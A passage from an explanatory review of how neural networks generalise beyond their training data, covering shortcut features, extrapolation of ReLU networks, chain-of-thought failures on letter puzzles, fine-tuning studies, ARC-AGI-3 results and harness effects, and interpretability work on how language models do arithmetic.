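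The experiment is useful because it uses real images, while earlier evidence for simplicity bias came mainly from artificial data. But the test patients came from the same collection as the training patients, so the experiment shows that training left useful features unused and doesn't measure failure on a different distribution. A hospital that judged the infrared classifier by accuracy alone might have been satisfied with it, because the problem showed only in comparison with the stained images.

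### What do networks output far from their data?

Many networks use the ReLU activation function, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. This makes their behaviour at great distances easy to work out. Take any input $x_0$ and move away from it in a fixed direction $v$, so that the input is $x_0+tv$ with $t$ growing. The total input to each unit in the first layer changes at a constant rate, so each unit switches on or off at most once. After the last switch, all the outputs of that layer are straight-line functions of $t$. The same argument then applies to the second layer, and so on. Beyond some finite distance, the whole network computes

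$$f(x_0+tv)=a+bt$$

exactly, whatever curve it fitted in the training data. Suppose a network has learned to square numbers between −1 and 1 and makes its last bend near the edge of that range, where the slope is about 2. At 3 it will return about 5 instead of 9. If the true relationship is a straight line, the same behaviour can be an advantage.

Classifiers are often unjustifiably confident on unfamiliar inputs. If two classes start with equal scores and the difference grows by 0.5 with each unit of distance from the training data, then after ten units the network assigns one class a probability of more than 99%, even if the input no longer resembles anything it was trained on.

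Pixels have a limited range of brightness, so real images don't move off to infinity like this. They become unfamiliar in other ways, such as being sketched or blurred. Kang and colleagues found the same drift towards the best constant answer on unfamiliar inputs from eight datasets, which included both images and text. For a classifier with ten equally common classes, that answer gives each class a probability of 10%, so the classifier becomes less confident as the inputs become less familiar.

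Kang and colleagues traced the drift through the layers. Training produces weights that respond strongly to the few combinations of features common in the training data. Unfamiliar inputs contain less of those combinations, so the weighted sums shrink from layer to layer and the biases make up more of the output. When they removed the input's contribution at a late layer, the output was close to the best constant answer.

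They also showed how to use this tendency to make a network decline unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a system earns 1 point for a correct label among ten, loses 4 for a wrong one and gets 0 for declining to answer. The best constant predictions of these rewards are $0.1\times1-0.9\times4=-3.5$ for each label and 0 for declining. As the images became stranger, a network trained to predict the rewards moved towards those values and declined more often. A standard classifier trained on the same images almost never declined, and it earned less as the shift grew.

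The drift towards the constant has known exceptions. Kang and colleagues found that images altered on purpose to fool a digit classifier moved its output further from the constant, even though the images were further from the training data. A network that estimates people's ages from photographs drifted towards the constant when the images were blurred, but predicted higher and higher ages when they were speckled with noise. Kang and colleagues suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. One of the eight datasets, a collection of Amazon reviews, also provides weaker evidence than the others, because they kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the network had misclassified, and a network is often less confident about inputs it misclassifies anyway.

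A narrow solution can fail with high or low confidence. Blurring removes the texture that the age network relies on, and noise adds more of it.

### Why a drop in accuracy is not enough

Even a perfect classifier can score lower on a new test set. If 2% of the labels in one test set are wrong and 12% in another, a classifier that always gives the true answer will score 98% on the first and 88% on the second, even though its solution isn't narrow. The new inputs may also be harder, because the images are blurred or the disease is at an earlier stage, and a general solution can't recover information that the input doesn't contain.

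The pneumonia data have several of these problems. Zech and colleagues used a program to label the Mount Sinai images from radiologists' reports, which counted a case as positive even if the report mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. Curators labelled the Indiana images by hand after reading the reports. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, used for inpatients too ill to go to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. Zech and colleagues point out that such differences can also raise the external score, for example if the training hospital's labels are noisy and the new hospital has selected clear cases.

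In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) report that their network for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays had an AUC of 0.76 on patients from the first year of the pandemic, but 0.67 on a second set from the same institution, collected over a longer period. A shortcut could explain the drop, but so could a change in the disease, the patients or the labels, and the two scores aren't enough to identify the cause.

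Comparing networks on the same inputs can show whether a failure comes from the data or from what the network learned. If one network gets the inputs right, they contain the answer and the labels are accurate enough to score it as correct, so another network's failure must come from what it learned. On Camelyon17, some models reached 95% accuracy on images from the new hospital, while others with the same in-distribution score did no better than chance. In the language experiment, one copy of BERT got two-thirds of the subject-object swaps right and another got none.

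The fifty ResNet-50 copies averaged under 20% accuracy on pixelated photographs and varied by only a few points, so their scores can't show whether the networks lacked the right features or the pixelation had destroyed those features in the photographs. BiT scored 55.5% on the same photographs, so at least that many were still recognisable, and pixelation alone can't account for all of ResNet-50's errors. For the 44.5% that BiT missed, either explanation remains possible.

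## Do language models fail in the same way?

The networks that failed on blurred photographs and swapped sentences had mostly trained on one dataset for one task. A large language model trains on much of the public internet. It might learn general solutions, as the transformers trained on thousands of regression problems did, because no narrow solution can fit so many tasks. Or it might still learn narrow solutions, but with an extended training space so large that people seldom ask about anything outside it.

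Test scores alone can't distinguish between these possibilities, because developers seldom disclose what their models trained on. Some researchers have therefore trained language models on artificial data whose contents they know exactly.

### Letter puzzles with known training data

Language models often do better on multi-step problems if they write out the intermediate steps before the answer, a method called chain-of-thought reasoning. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that have learned to write such steps can use them on new problems.

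The puzzles use two operations on strings of letters. "Rotate" moves every letter 13 places through the alphabet, so A becomes N and N becomes A. "Shift" moves the first letter to the end. Each question gives a string and a pair of operations, and the model must write the intermediate string and then the answer. For example, if the string is APPL and the operations are rotate and then shift, the model should write NCCY and then CCYN.

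Zhao and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on some pairs of operations, then tested them on both those pairs and new ones. The models got both the steps and the answer right 100% of the time on pairs from the training data, 0.01% of the time on a new pair of familiar operations, and 0% of the time on a pair that included an operation missing from the training data.

The 0% result is unsurprising because the questions name each operation with an arbitrary symbol, and a learner that has never seen the symbol for "shift" in use cannot know what it means. The 0.01% result is more informative because the training data contained three of the four possible pairs, with each operation appearing in both positions. A network that carried out one instruction after the other would have got everything right.

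| Pairs in training | Pair in the test | Intermediate string right | Answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| rotate-rotate, rotate-shift, shift-rotate | shift-shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| rotate-shift, shift-rotate, shift-shift | rotate-rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
| rotate-shift | shift-rotate | 0% | 100% |
| shift-rotate | rotate-shift | 0% | 100% |

In the first two rows, the networks carried out the first operation correctly and then went wrong. For example, a network trained only on rotate-shift received HUSP with the instruction to rotate it twice, which should give HUSP again. It correctly wrote UHFC for the first rotation, but then labeled the next operation a shift and answered HFCU.

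This habit also explains the 0.01% accuracy. A network that always shifts after rotating answers a rotate-rotate question correctly only if both procedures give the same string. With four letters, that requires neighbouring letters to be 13 places apart, as in ANAN. Only 26 of the 456,976 possible strings, or 0.006%, meet this condition. Zhao and colleagues also traced the few correct answers to strings like ANAN.

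The last two rows show the opposite problem. Rotating and shifting give the same result in either order, so a network that had learned only rotate-shift got every shift-rotate answer right with the wrong steps. Given APPL, it would write NCCY instead of PPLA as the intermediate step, but still reach the correct answer, CCYN. If only the answers had been checked, the network would have seemed to generalise perfectly.

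Zhao and colleagues then added an operation that reverses the string, because the order of reversing and shifting changes the result. Networks trained to shift and then reverse got every question wrong when asked to reverse and then shift. Networks trained on three other pairs of operations and asked to reverse twice were right 9.19% of the time. Always shifting after the first reversal would have given the right answer for about 1 string in 26 (3.8%), so these networks occasionally did better than repeating a familiar pair.

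A little fine-tuning repaired the failure on new pairs, even when examples of the new pair made up only about 0.015% of the data. In a million examples that would be 150, far too few to memorise the answers for 456,976 strings, so the network must have reused what it had learned about the operations. Zhao and colleagues regard such fine-tuning as a patch that slightly widens the range of familiar data. This fairly describes the network's need for examples of each new pair, but it omits how far the network generalised from so few.

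Failures on new strings were harder to fix. When the test strings contained familiar letters in unfamiliar orders, or letters missing from the training data, accuracy fell to zero. Fine-tuning helped only if the fine-tuning data included strings very similar to the test strings. The missing letters are similar to the fourth digit in Marcus's copying experiment. A transformer learns a separate list of numbers for each symbol, so it isn't trained to process a symbol it never receives.

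### Other lengths, noisy questions and larger models

Networks trained on four-letter strings got every question about four-letter strings right and every question about strings of two, three, five or six letters wrong. When asked to rotate and then shift IGLLQ, a network should write VTYYD and then TYYDV. It wrote TYY and then TYYV, which has four letters like the training strings. When every training string has four letters, a rule that always writes four letters fits the data. Packing the training text into segments of varying length improved the results, but padding it to a fixed length did not.

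Changing the number of steps caused the same kind of failure. A network trained only on two-step questions was given AABD to rotate once, which should produce NNOQ. It wrote NOAZNNOQ as an intermediate string and then answered AABD, the result of rotating twice.

Accuracy also fell as Zhao and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced more symbols in a question. Insertions lowered it the most. Part of this drop is hard to interpret because some changes alter the task. For instance, deleting one of two operations turns a two-step question into a one-step question.

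The networks trained from scratch had between 62,000 and 3 billion weights, and size made little difference to the pattern. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned two pretrained models on the puzzles, with these results.

| Test after fine-tuning | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs from the training data | 100% | 100% |
| New pair of familiar operations | 8.52% | 0.01% |
| Pair with an unfamiliar operation | 0% | 0% |
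| One step instead of two | 0% | 0% |
| Three steps instead of two | 0% | 0.26% |
| 5% of symbols disturbed | 32.30% | 9.96% |
| 30% of symbols disturbed | 1.09% | 0.22% |

Pretraining on a huge range of text therefore did not stop these models from learning a narrow solution during fine-tuning. The fine-tuning was long and monotonous, with 24,000 steps of 128 examples each, or about three million examples of a few operations. Before fine-tuning, the models answered at random because they had not learned what the operation symbols meant. The experiment measures what they learned from the fine-tuning data, not whether they could follow the same operations if given an explanation in words.

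Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution and extend this to large models in general. Their experiments include too few kinds of task to support that extension. With two operations, a model tested on a new pair had trained on at most three kinds of task. In the regression experiments by Raventós and colleagues, transformers trained on up to about 64 tasks also learned a narrow solution, and they learned the general one only when trained on thousands. The letter puzzles confirm that writing out steps does not protect a network from the effects of narrow data, but they don't test what happens when the data are varied.

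### Does the theory predict these failures?

Zhao and colleagues support their account with an upper limit on test risk. If $B$ is the largest possible loss, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$R_Q(\theta)\;\le\;\hat R(\theta)+2B\,\Delta+B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

The training risk $\hat R$, the OOD risk $R_Q$ and the number of training examples $n$ are defined as before. The term $\Delta$ is the total variation distance between the training and test processes, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of examples. It is 0 if the processes are the same and 1 if they never produce the same example.

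Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right one 0, the network makes no training errors, and $n$ is large enough to ignore the last term. If a tenth of the test questions are of a kind that never occurs in training, then $\Delta=0.1$ and the error rate is at most 20%. If all the test questions are new, as with a new pair of operations, then $\Delta=1$ and the formula gives a limit of 200%, which rules nothing out because no error rate can exceed 100%.

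Training on even binary numbers and testing on odd ones also gives $\Delta=1$. In Mitchell and Bowers's version of this test, an ordinary network mostly failed and one with shared weights passed. The limit is the same for both networks because $\Delta$ depends only on the data, not on the solution the network has learned. A large $\Delta$ allows failure but doesn't make it likely.

The last term is valid only for a network fixed before the training examples were drawn, but training picks the network to fit those examples. A network that had merely memorised them could exceed the limit even on in-distribution data.

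A second theorem does predict that the chance of success falls exponentially with the number of new elements in a question. But Zhao and colleagues derive it by assuming that every new letter, operation or combination multiplies that chance by a factor below 1. A network with a general solution would not meet that assumption. The theorem therefore adds little to the experimental evidence that their networks failed.

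### Equal practice scores, unequal transfer

Fine-tuning on narrow data can also produce models that look equally good and differ in what they can do next. Xu (2026), in *A Cost That Practice Accuracy Hides*, taught a model with 2 billion weights, MiniCPM5-2B, two invented rules about a fictional battery. One of them makes the usable charge $Q$ depend on the current $I$:

$$Q=Q_0\left(1-k\sqrt{I/I_0}\right).$$

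The model generated its own training data by answering 128 practice questions with a sheet of the rules in its prompt, and Xu kept the answers that reached the correct result. In a second version, the prompt also contained a worked solution to the question. Xu then fine-tuned separate copies of the model on the two sets of answers, with the sheet and solutions removed from the prompts so that the copies had to learn the rules themselves.

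Every practice question involved a single period of constant current. For example, a battery with $Q_0=15$, $k=1/6$ and $I_0=4$ starts 80% full and delivers 16 amperes for 15 minutes. Its usable charge is $15(1-\tfrac16\cdot 2)=10$ ampere-hours. It delivers 4 ampere-hours, or 40% of that, and ends 40% full. The harder test had two periods in a row, so the model had to apply the same rule twice. A battery with $Q_0=20$ that starts 70% full might deliver 9 amperes for 35 minutes and then 16 amperes for 15. The usable charge is 15 ampere-hours in the first period and 13.3 in the second, so the battery loses 35% and then 30%, and ends 5% full.

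| Test after six passes through the training data | Trained on answers written with the rules only | Trained on answers written with rules and worked solutions |
|---|---|---|
| One period | 86.1% | 83.3% |
| Two periods | 59.0% | 34.7% |
| One period, new numerical values | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Two periods, new numerical values | 58.3% | 23.6% |

The two versions scored the same on practice-like questions with new values but differed by 34.7 points on two-period questions (95% interval 25.7 to 43.8). This is another case of underspecification, caused by a choice about how to write the training data. The equal scores don't prove equal knowledge, because there were only 24 one-period questions and the interval for the difference on them runs from −9.7 to 9.7 points.

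With the rule sheet in its prompt, the original model answered 98.3% of the questions with new values correctly. It could already apply an unfamiliar rule twice, but the fine-tuned copies lacked a way to do this from memory. On questions with two discharge currents, about 40% of the answers from both versions treated the capacity as constant, the familiar textbook assumption. The same copies used the new rule in 89% of their answers to the corresponding one-period questions.

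To explain the gap, Xu supposes that the model has two ways of producing an answer. A general route applies the rule in any situation, and a "support-bound route" is a narrow solution that works only on questions like those in practice. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how strongly the training data reinforce the general and support-bound routes, training from zero keeps their contributions to the answer in the ratio $\alpha^2:\beta^2$, however long it lasts. The two-feature classifier behaved the same way when its shortcut was always right.

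Suppose one model's training data reinforces the general route twice as strongly as the support-bound route, and another model's data does the reverse. Both models can reach full output on practice questions. Where the support-bound route no longer works, the first model keeps 80% of its output and the second keeps 20%. Practice scores therefore measure how far training has gone, but not which route it has strengthened.

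Xu found the gap unexpectedly, then confirmed it on new questions in a test with criteria recorded in advance. Xu wrote this account after both sets of results, so its agreement with them is not evidence for the account.

Before the test with new numerical values, Xu recorded what different versions of the account predicted. If the support-bound route depended on the particular values in the training data, the model trained with worked solutions should have fallen at least 10 points behind on one-period questions. If the route depended on there being a single period, scores should have stayed close on one-period questions, and the gap should have remained on two-period questions. Xu gave the second outcome a 55% probability, and it occurred.

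Later predictions were less successful. Worked solutions led to shorter training answers, so six passes gave that version of the model less text to learn from. Training it for ten passes roughly equalized the amount of text and reduced the gap on two-period questions from 24.3 points to 16.3. Xu then repeated the study with newly written answers. The gap after six passes was 14.6 points, in the predicted direction. After the adjustment, it was 6.2 points, with an interval from −6.3 to 18.8, which missed the recorded criterion of 10 points. Xu had given that criterion only a 30% chance of being met. With the second set of answers, worked solutions may only have slowed learning.

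Xu also tried adding only the final answer to the rule sheet, expecting a result close to training with the rules alone. After six and eight passes, the model's one-period scores were too low for the planned comparison. After ten passes, its two-period score was about halfway between the other two. The predictions are in Xu's own records, not an outside registry, and the comparison covers one model and one invented subject. The comparison is good evidence that large differences can exist despite equal practice scores, but weak evidence for the two routes.

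### Frontier models on unfamiliar games

The 98.3% result suggests that a model's ability to use new rules in its prompt may generalize much further than what it learns from narrow fine-tuning. The ARC Prize Foundation tests this ability in the most advanced models with tasks meant to be unfamiliar. In its first two benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the model has to infer the pattern behind a few pairs of inputs and outputs. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by playing.

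Every frontier model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 at its release, according to the news site The Decoder in *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The scoring is severe because, for each level, it squares the ratio of a human's number of actions to the model's, so a model that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 gets 1%. In a separate trial, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-made harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. It scored 0% on an unfamiliar game. The harness contained a strategy written by people, which was also a narrow solution.

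Scores then rose very quickly. The following are from ARC Prize's *Results*, a list that runs to 20 November 2026.

| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 | September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | October | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
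| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |

Several models do very well on the older puzzles and badly on the games. This may be because they learned a way of solving static puzzles that is useless in a game. But the games are also harder, their scoring penalises wasted actions, and results depend heavily on the harness.

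ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how heavily a model's score can depend on the harness. The Standard harness is the same for every provider and carries forward only the notes the model saves. With it, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning the settings allowed. With a harness that uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9%. The list of results doesn't name the harness used for its entries, but its figure for GPT-6 is close to 99.9%.

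An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown a similar effect, going from 7.8% to 38.3% with two such settings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The title of OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a smaller gain, so the two percentages may not refer to the same set of games. The official harness had discarded the model's reasoning after every action. Low scores on unfamiliar games can therefore reflect what a model is allowed to remember, even if its way of learning a new game is sound.

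Astra's play is evidence that language models can handle tasks they have not met before. With OpenAI's context management, it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. It wrote compact notes on where objects were and how they interacted, in a shorthand it made up for the game. ARC Prize calls this meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence. It notes that the games are deterministic, closed-ended and tightly limited in scope.

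Although the individual games were new, the type of game was already known by September. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public, and could have trained it on similar puzzles. There is no proof that it did. Opus 5's improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller on Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a Witness game with common mechanics before making its first move, but scored lower than Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way.

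Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on that kind of game, although Witness can't show what data Anthropic used. The result resembles those of Zhao and Xu, whose models failed when familiar parts were combined in a new way. But a single game is weak evidence, and later models have scored far higher on ARC-AGI-3 than the one tested.

The regression experiments suggest how to reconcile these results. Transformers trained on enough tasks learned a procedure for fitting lines, but it worked equally well in a region missing from the training data only if those tasks were varied enough. If developers trained their models on many small games, success on new games of the same type would show that the models had learned a procedure for working out games. This is much more than memorising, but it would not show how far the procedure extends. If the developers used no similar games in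 training, the same scores would be evidence of a far broader ability.

### When is a task outside undisclosed training data?

To show that an input lies outside the training space, researchers need to know where the training examples are. Marcus could list his, but outsiders cannot list the documents used to pretrain a commercial language model or the problems used in its later training. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore cannot measure how far a question is from such a model's data.

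Without knowing what is in a model's training data, we find its successes and failures equally hard to interpret. Suppose half the questions in a test have close copies in the training data. A model that answers only those questions correctly scores 50%, but so does a model that correctly answers half of the familiar questions and half of the unfamiliar ones. We also can't test the claim that language models learn only narrow solutions if we decide afterwards that whatever a model solved was inside its extended training space and whatever it failed was outside. No result could then count against the claim. Its defenders can make it testable by naming in advance a kind of task that models should fail.

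To limit overfitting and leaks, the organisers of ARC-AGI report top scores only for unpublished tasks, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Developers can still practise the format, even if they can't see the questions. They have a reason to do so, since ARC Prize observed that OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published ARC-AGI results with their models in 2025. Models are therefore probably least familiar with a benchmark when it is first released.

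Xu's study has a control that does not require knowing the pretraining data. Before any fine-tuning, the model got 0 of 48 one-period questions right without the rule sheet, so it did not already know the rules. With the sheet, it could solve nearly all the questions, so a low score would not just mean that the task was too hard. Xu excluded another model, Qwen3-1.7B, because it failed some of the questions even with the sheet.

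A fair test also needs questions that can be answered from the information given. Failing to guess the meaning of an unknown symbol is not evidence of how a network generalises. Human results are a useful check. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people received the same information as the models and had one attempt at each game. Each game in the final set was beaten by at least two people. The organisers had removed or revised games that proved too difficult, so the claim that humans can solve 100% of them is partly a result of that selection. The results still show that the games can be solved without prior practice.

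Evaluators should also fix the harness, the software around the model, beforehand. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general settings available to all of a provider's customers but rejects software that was built for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format. That rule lets a provider preserve its model's memory but doesn't let people supply the strategy.

The most direct evidence would come from pairs of equally hard tasks that differ in one respect, such as a familiar game and a version with one rule changed. A model with a general solution should do about equally well on both. Testing people who are new to both versions can confirm that the change has not made the game harder. But a lower score on the altered version would show only one place where the extended training space ends, and equal scores might mean that the training data included the altered version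 too.

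## What do the computations inside networks show?

Outsiders can't see what a commercial model was trained on, but anyone can inspect a network whose weights are public. If a network has learned a narrow solution, its weights might contain separate mechanisms for separate groups of inputs, rather than the single mechanism a general solution would use. Researchers could then find the weakness without first finding an input that exposes it.

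### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns that pixel's colour. Running the network at every position produces the picture, so the picture shows the network's output for every input it can receive. Plotting a hidden unit's output in the same way gives a picture of what that unit computes.

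One of the networks evolved on Picbreeder, a website where visitors looked at 15 images at a time and chose the parents of the next generation. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT then made random changes to the networks behind the chosen images, sometimes adding units and connections. Visitors chose whatever looked interesting, with no fixed target. Kumar and colleagues trained the other network, which had the same architecture but new random weights, to reproduce the skull using gradient descent. The two networks produce pictures that look identical.

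In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate hidden units correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the network trained by gradient descent, twelve layers of irregular patterns come first, and symmetry appears only in the output layer.

Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, one weight changed the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink, while the rest of the picture stayed intact. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the whole picture and almost always broke its symmetry. They call a representation "fractured" if the network computes the same thing in several disconnected places, and "entangled" if parts that should be independent affect one another.

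A one-line function shows what fracture means. Suppose the task is to return $|x|$, the size of a number without its sign. A unified network computes $|x|$ once and multiplies it by a weight $a$. A fractured one treats the two sides separately:

$$f(x)=a\max(x,0)+b\max(-x,0).$$

With $a=b=1$, both networks are right for every number. If we change $a$ to 2, the unified network returns $2|x|$, which is still symmetric, but the fractured one doubles only the positive side. Now suppose the task changes to $2|x|$ and all the new training examples are positive. Gradient descent would fix the unified network for every number, but it would never change $b$ in the fractured one because, as in Marcus's copying network, the weight's input is always 0.

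Fracture can make a network harder to adapt without causing errors in its current outputs. The trained skull network gets every pixel right, so an ordinary test of its outputs would not detect the fracture.

Units could look disordered even if the features were orderly but spread across several units. Kumar and colleagues checked for this by examining combinations of units and by changing many weights at once in random directions, and the contrast remained. It also appeared with two other pictures. But these are tiny networks that each draw one image, and the work is a position paper, which sets out a hypothesis for others to test. Kumar and colleagues also don't blame gradient descent alone. In an earlier experiment, NEAT produced more bloated networks when it had to match a given picture without human choices, so having a fixed target may matter more than the algorithm.

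The extension to large language models rests on analogy and a handful of prompts. GPT-3 correctly counted 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers as 9 things in all three trials, but counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 animals every time. Kumar and colleagues conclude that it used different mechanisms for the two sums. The answers alone can't establish this, because a single adding mechanism would also give a wrong total if an earlier part of the network passed it the wrong numbers. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to look inside a model while it does arithmetic.

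### Arithmetic from partial rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models, mainly Llama3-8B, do arithmetic. They used activation patching to find the components involved. They ran the model on a question such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced one component's output with its output for another question, such as "21 + 17 =". If 158 becomes less likely and 38 more likely, the component helps determine the answer.

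A few attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, copied the numbers and the operation to the last position. The feed-forward layers in the second half of the network then produced the answer. About 1.5% of the neurons in each of those layers, or about 200, were enough to keep most of the model's performance.

Most of these neurons responded to a simple numerical pattern. One was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of answers in that range. Others responded to a remainder, a pattern of digits or two equal numbers. Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation into such types, and call the collection a "bag of heuristics".

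Rules like these can give an exact answer together, though none does so alone. Suppose one rule raises the scores of answers from 150 to 179, another those ending in 8, and a third those that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The numbers 158, 168 and 178 satisfy the first two rules, but only 158 also satisfies the third, so it gets the highest score.

To test whether the model depends on its rules, Nikankin and colleagues disabled all the neurons that implement one type of rule. On questions where that type of rule applied, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. It fell less on other questions. A partial drop makes sense if several rules support each answer. For each question, they then disabled the neurons whose rules matched it. This lowered accuracy far more than disabling the same number of neurons with unrelated rules.

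They repeated this test on saved copies of another model, Pythia-6.9B, from different stages of its training. Disabling 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage, from 23,000 to 143,000 training steps. The rules built up gradually, with no sign of the late switch between mechanisms seen in grokking.

A shortage of rules did not explain Llama3-8B's mistakes. The model had more matching neurons on the questions it got wrong than on those it got right, but together those neurons raised the correct answer's score slightly less.

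These experiments used only numbers that the model processes as a single symbol, which for Llama3-8B means 0 to 1,000. They show how the model computes within that range, and the claim that its rules fail outside it is an inference. Nikankin and colleagues chose the categories of rule themselves, and they warn that doing so may impose human concepts on a network.

### Does each context have its own mechanism?

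If arithmetic in language models were fractured in the way Kumar and colleagues suggest, the models might use different neurons for a word problem than for the same calculation in symbols. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested this in three Llama-3 models by posing the same calculations in symbols, in words and as Python code. Accuracy varied with the format. On multiplication, Llama-3-8B was right 75.4% of the time with symbols, 65.3% with word problems and 96.9% with code.

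Yet many of the most important neurons were the same in all three formats. Disabling them impaired the model's arithmetic in each format, while disabling the same number of randomly chosen neurons had little effect. When the model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, Naganna and colleagues copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80–85% of those in multiplication.

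The result is evidence against the network having a separate set of neurons for writing the answer in each format. It is weaker evidence about why the failures happened, because the copied activity comes from late layers in a run that had already computed the answer. The original mistake could still arise in earlier layers or attention heads that handle each format differently, which the experiment did not alter.

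The rules may also be more ordered than the word "bag" implies. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found groups of neurons that handle the units, tens and hundreds separately, even in models that read "347" as one symbol. They ran a model on 347 + 231, which is 578, and replaced the activity of its units group with the activity from 261 + 512, which is 773. The model answered 573, so only the last digit changed.

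This swap worked in between 7.5% and 68.5% of cases, depending on the model, the operation and the digit. The groups were also large. In Llama 3 8B, about 60% of the neurons in each layer they examined belonged to one of the addition groups, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed. The main tests avoided sums with carries, where the columns affect one another. (Baeumel and colleagues report the same mechanisms in a supplementary experiment with carries.)

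*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) describes an even more regular method, in which models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them by a process like turning the hand of a clock. On a clock with ten hours, moving the hand 5 hours on from 7 brings it to 2, the last digit of 12. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) reviews evidence for both orderly algorithms and partial rules, including earlier work that found attention heads that pass on carries.

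These accounts conflict less than their titles suggest, because they can describe the same neuron in different ways. A neuron that responds to answers ending in 8 can be described as a partial rule, as part of the group for the units digit, or as a position on a clock. The accounts disagree mainly about how much structure connects the neurons. None of these findings directly measures how networks perform on larger numbers.

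### Patchworks that work and algorithms that fail

Partial rules can cover a whole task if the task is finite, so finding them in a network doesn't prove that its solution is narrow. With 34 ranges of 30 numbers each, ten last digits and three remainders, the earlier example would have 47 rules. These would be enough to pick out every answer from 0 to 1,000, although 501,501 pairs of whole numbers have a sum in that range. The last-digit and remainder rules hold for numbers of any size, but the range rules stop at 1,019. Beyond that, the other rules would favour every thirtieth number equally.

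Board games are finite tasks. Kumar and colleagues describe a network that predicts legal moves in Othello using many local rules, each tied to particular squares. This is an inelegant way to represent the game, but the board never gets bigger. Nikankin and colleagues accept that such rules could be enough for a board game, but they don't expect any heuristic for arithmetic to work for all numbers.

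An orderly procedure can still have a limited range. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) describes the carry in a language model as a continuous quantity that the model rounds to a whole number, with some noise. In 347 + 252 = 599, the last two columns add up to 99, so the carry into the hundreds column would be 0.99 and should round down to 0. An error of 0.02 would push it past 1 and change the answer to 699. In a ten-digit sum, the carry can be within a billionth of the boundary, so the same procedure needs far greater precision. *Close enough?* (2026) notes that, on this account, errors in ten-digit sums tend to be off by one.

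Models may also look too few columns ahead. A model that writes the answer to 147 + 255 from left to right must calculate carries from columns it hasn't written yet. The tens digits add up to 9, which gives no carry by itself, but the units add up to 12, and their carry turns the 9 into 10. A procedure that looked only one column ahead would start the answer with 3 instead of 4. It would still get a digit right whenever the next column didn't add up to exactly 9.

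Whether a network learns a proper carry seems to depend on its training. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small transformer trained only on multiplication, with the numbers written in a suitable format, builds an explicit representation of the carry. It attributes the partial rules in large models to training data that never forced them to learn a systematic carry. This resembles the regression experiments, where transformers learned the general solution only when there were enough training tasks. However, nobody has yet shown that this explanation is right by changing the arithmetic in a large model's training data.

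### The same task with different internal dynamics

Studying a network's internal mechanism is more informative when researchers also test the network beyond its training range. *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Turner, Dabholkar and Barak, 2021) does both for recurrent networks, whose activity at each moment depends on their activity the moment before.

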